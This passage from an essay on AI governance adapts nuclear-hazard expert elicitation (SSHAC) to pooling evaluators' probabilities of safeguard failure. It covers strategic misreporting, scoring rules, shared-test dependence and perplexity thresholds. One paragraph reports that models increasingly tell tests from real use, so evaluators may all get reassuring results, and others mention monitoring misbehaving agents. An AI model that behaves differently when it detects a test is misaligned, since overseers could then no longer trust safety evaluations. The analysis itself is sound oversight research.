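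The committee wanted a distribution that covers the range of defensible views and gives each one an appropriate weight, which a belief set doesn't do. It didn't expect the experts to agree on one model. In trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single ground-motion model they would use, but when they spread weights across all the models, their weights were remarkably similar.

The third step deals with outliers. Each expert on a panel of five would normally get a fifth of the weight. If one expert can't support an extreme estimate with data or reasoning, and perhaps only one specialist in a hundred would share it, the facilitator can reduce that estimate's weight to 1/100. In the hypothetical example above, this would lower the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

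The majority of experts may be wrong. The Commission later found that some people had misread the procedure as a poll of experts, so in 2012 it redefined the goal as capturing the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". Under this standard, an unpopular estimate should keep its weight if good evidence supports it, though someone still has to judge the evidence.

AI regulators couldn't run the full procedure for every model. A study of volcanic hazards at Yucca Mountain, a proposed site for nuclear waste, took about two and a half years with ten experts. Later panels of four or five experts took about a year each. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* recommends starting with a small study to check whether new information has made an existing large study outdated. An AI regulator could similarly run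 a full study on a recurring question, such as how well monitoring catches misbehaving AI agents, and a short check for each new model.

### Reports chosen for their effect

SSHAC's procedure works best when the experts mainly want the right answer. An evaluator who cares about the decision may instead choose a number to influence it.

Suppose a regulator averages the evaluators' probabilities of failure and allows a release if the average is below 0.32. Evaluators 1 and 2 honestly report 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.35, so the regulator blocks the release even though both evaluators want it to go ahead. If Evaluator 1 reports 0 instead, the average falls to 0.30 and the regulator allows it. Evaluator 2 could get the same result with a less conspicuous lie by reporting 0.53. An evaluator who wanted to stop a release could exaggerate the probability of failure.

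With three or more evaluators, the median is harder to manipulate than the mean. If a third evaluator reports 0.35, the mean and the median are both 0.35. When Evaluator 1 then lowers its report from 0.1 to 0, the mean drops to about 0.317 and the regulator allows the release, but the median stays at 0.35. The evaluator in the middle could still change the median, though, and the median doesn't reflect how high the highest estimate is.

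The regulator could also penalise inaccurate reports. Suppose an evaluator who reports r pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the safeguards fail and r² if they work. If its true probability is p, it expects to pay:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected penalty is lowest when r = p, so an honest report minimizes it. But reporting 0 when the honest answer is 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty, and even a modest interest in the release could outweigh that. Also, if the regulator holds the model back, the reports can't be scored, because nobody learns whether the safeguards would have failed. As with weights based on track records, the regulator needs questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how often attackers will get past the safeguards in next month's trial.

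It is simpler for the regulator to ask an evaluator what new evidence justifies a changed report. Evaluator 1 has to report less than 0.04 to get the average below the limit. To move honestly from 0.1 to 0.04, the evaluator would need new evidence that is about 2.7 times as likely if the safeguards work as if they fail.

### Shared tests

Honest reports can mislead a regulator too, if several of them depend on the same test. Suppose Evaluator 1 bases its probability of 0.1 on a test that the developer ran. The developer then hires a third evaluator, who reads the same results and also reports 0.1. The average of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 is 0.27, so the regulator now allows the release, although nobody has run a new test. The third evaluator deserves less weight than someone with separate evidence, but still some, because a second reader may notice a mistake in the test.

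Budnitz and colleagues considered equal weights appropriate only if experts are equally credible and either independent or equally dependent on one another. They thought complete independence was virtually impossible, which is one reason they wanted every expert to study the same data and models. Studying the same material makes equal weights fairer.

Evaluators who run separate tests may also share a source of error. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so several evaluators could get the same reassuring result and all be wrong.

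### What triggers a joint limit

Regulators and developers may also disagree about whether a model has reached an agreed limit, especially if the limit applies to capability, which is hard to measure. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A perplexity of 8 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words.

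But perplexity does not reflect much of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model better at those tasks without lowering its perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity could lead companies to use more reinforcement learning.

Suppose two companies agree to add safeguards once a model's perplexity falls below 6. Company A improves its models mainly by training them to predict text, and soon gets below 6. Company B stops at 6.5 and makes its model more capable through reinforcement learning. Company B's model may be more dangerous, but only Company A has to add safeguards. Each company might have signed because it expected the other to reach the limit first. Their agreement would then resemble that of the two duellists.

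If one evaluator measures perplexity and another measures success at long tasks, pooling their results can't settle a dispute between them, because the results estimate different quantities. The parties have to agree beforehand on the measure, the test material, who runs the test and what result triggers the limit. Even a limit set by one company can be unclear, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

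### A reporting procedure

None of the rules or proposals above contains the following procedure, which is an inference from these cases. A regulator could ask each evaluator to report four things separately:

1. The evidence: which tests it relied on, who ran them, what access it had and which other evaluators used the same results.
2. The probabilities: how likely each main ground and each kind of failure is, with a range where the evidence doesn't support a single number.
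3. The harms: how bad each kind of failure would be, and for whom.
4. The verdict: what it recommends, what finding would reverse that recommendation and what it stands to gain from the decision.

The evaluators would first report without seeing one another's answers, then exchange evidence and revise. The regulator would keep both versions. The first shows what each evaluator believed before hearing the others, and a large change without new evidence would need an explanation. The regulator should also fix its limit and its method of combining probabilities before any reports arrive, so that it can't choose them to get the answer it wants.

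In the release example, both evaluators would still recommend release under the fourth heading. But the regulator would also see that Evaluator 1 considers failure very harmful and Evaluator 2 considers it likely. The regulator could then ask Evaluator 1 what it would recommend if Evaluator 2 were right about the probability of failure, and Evaluator 1 would recommend holding the model back.
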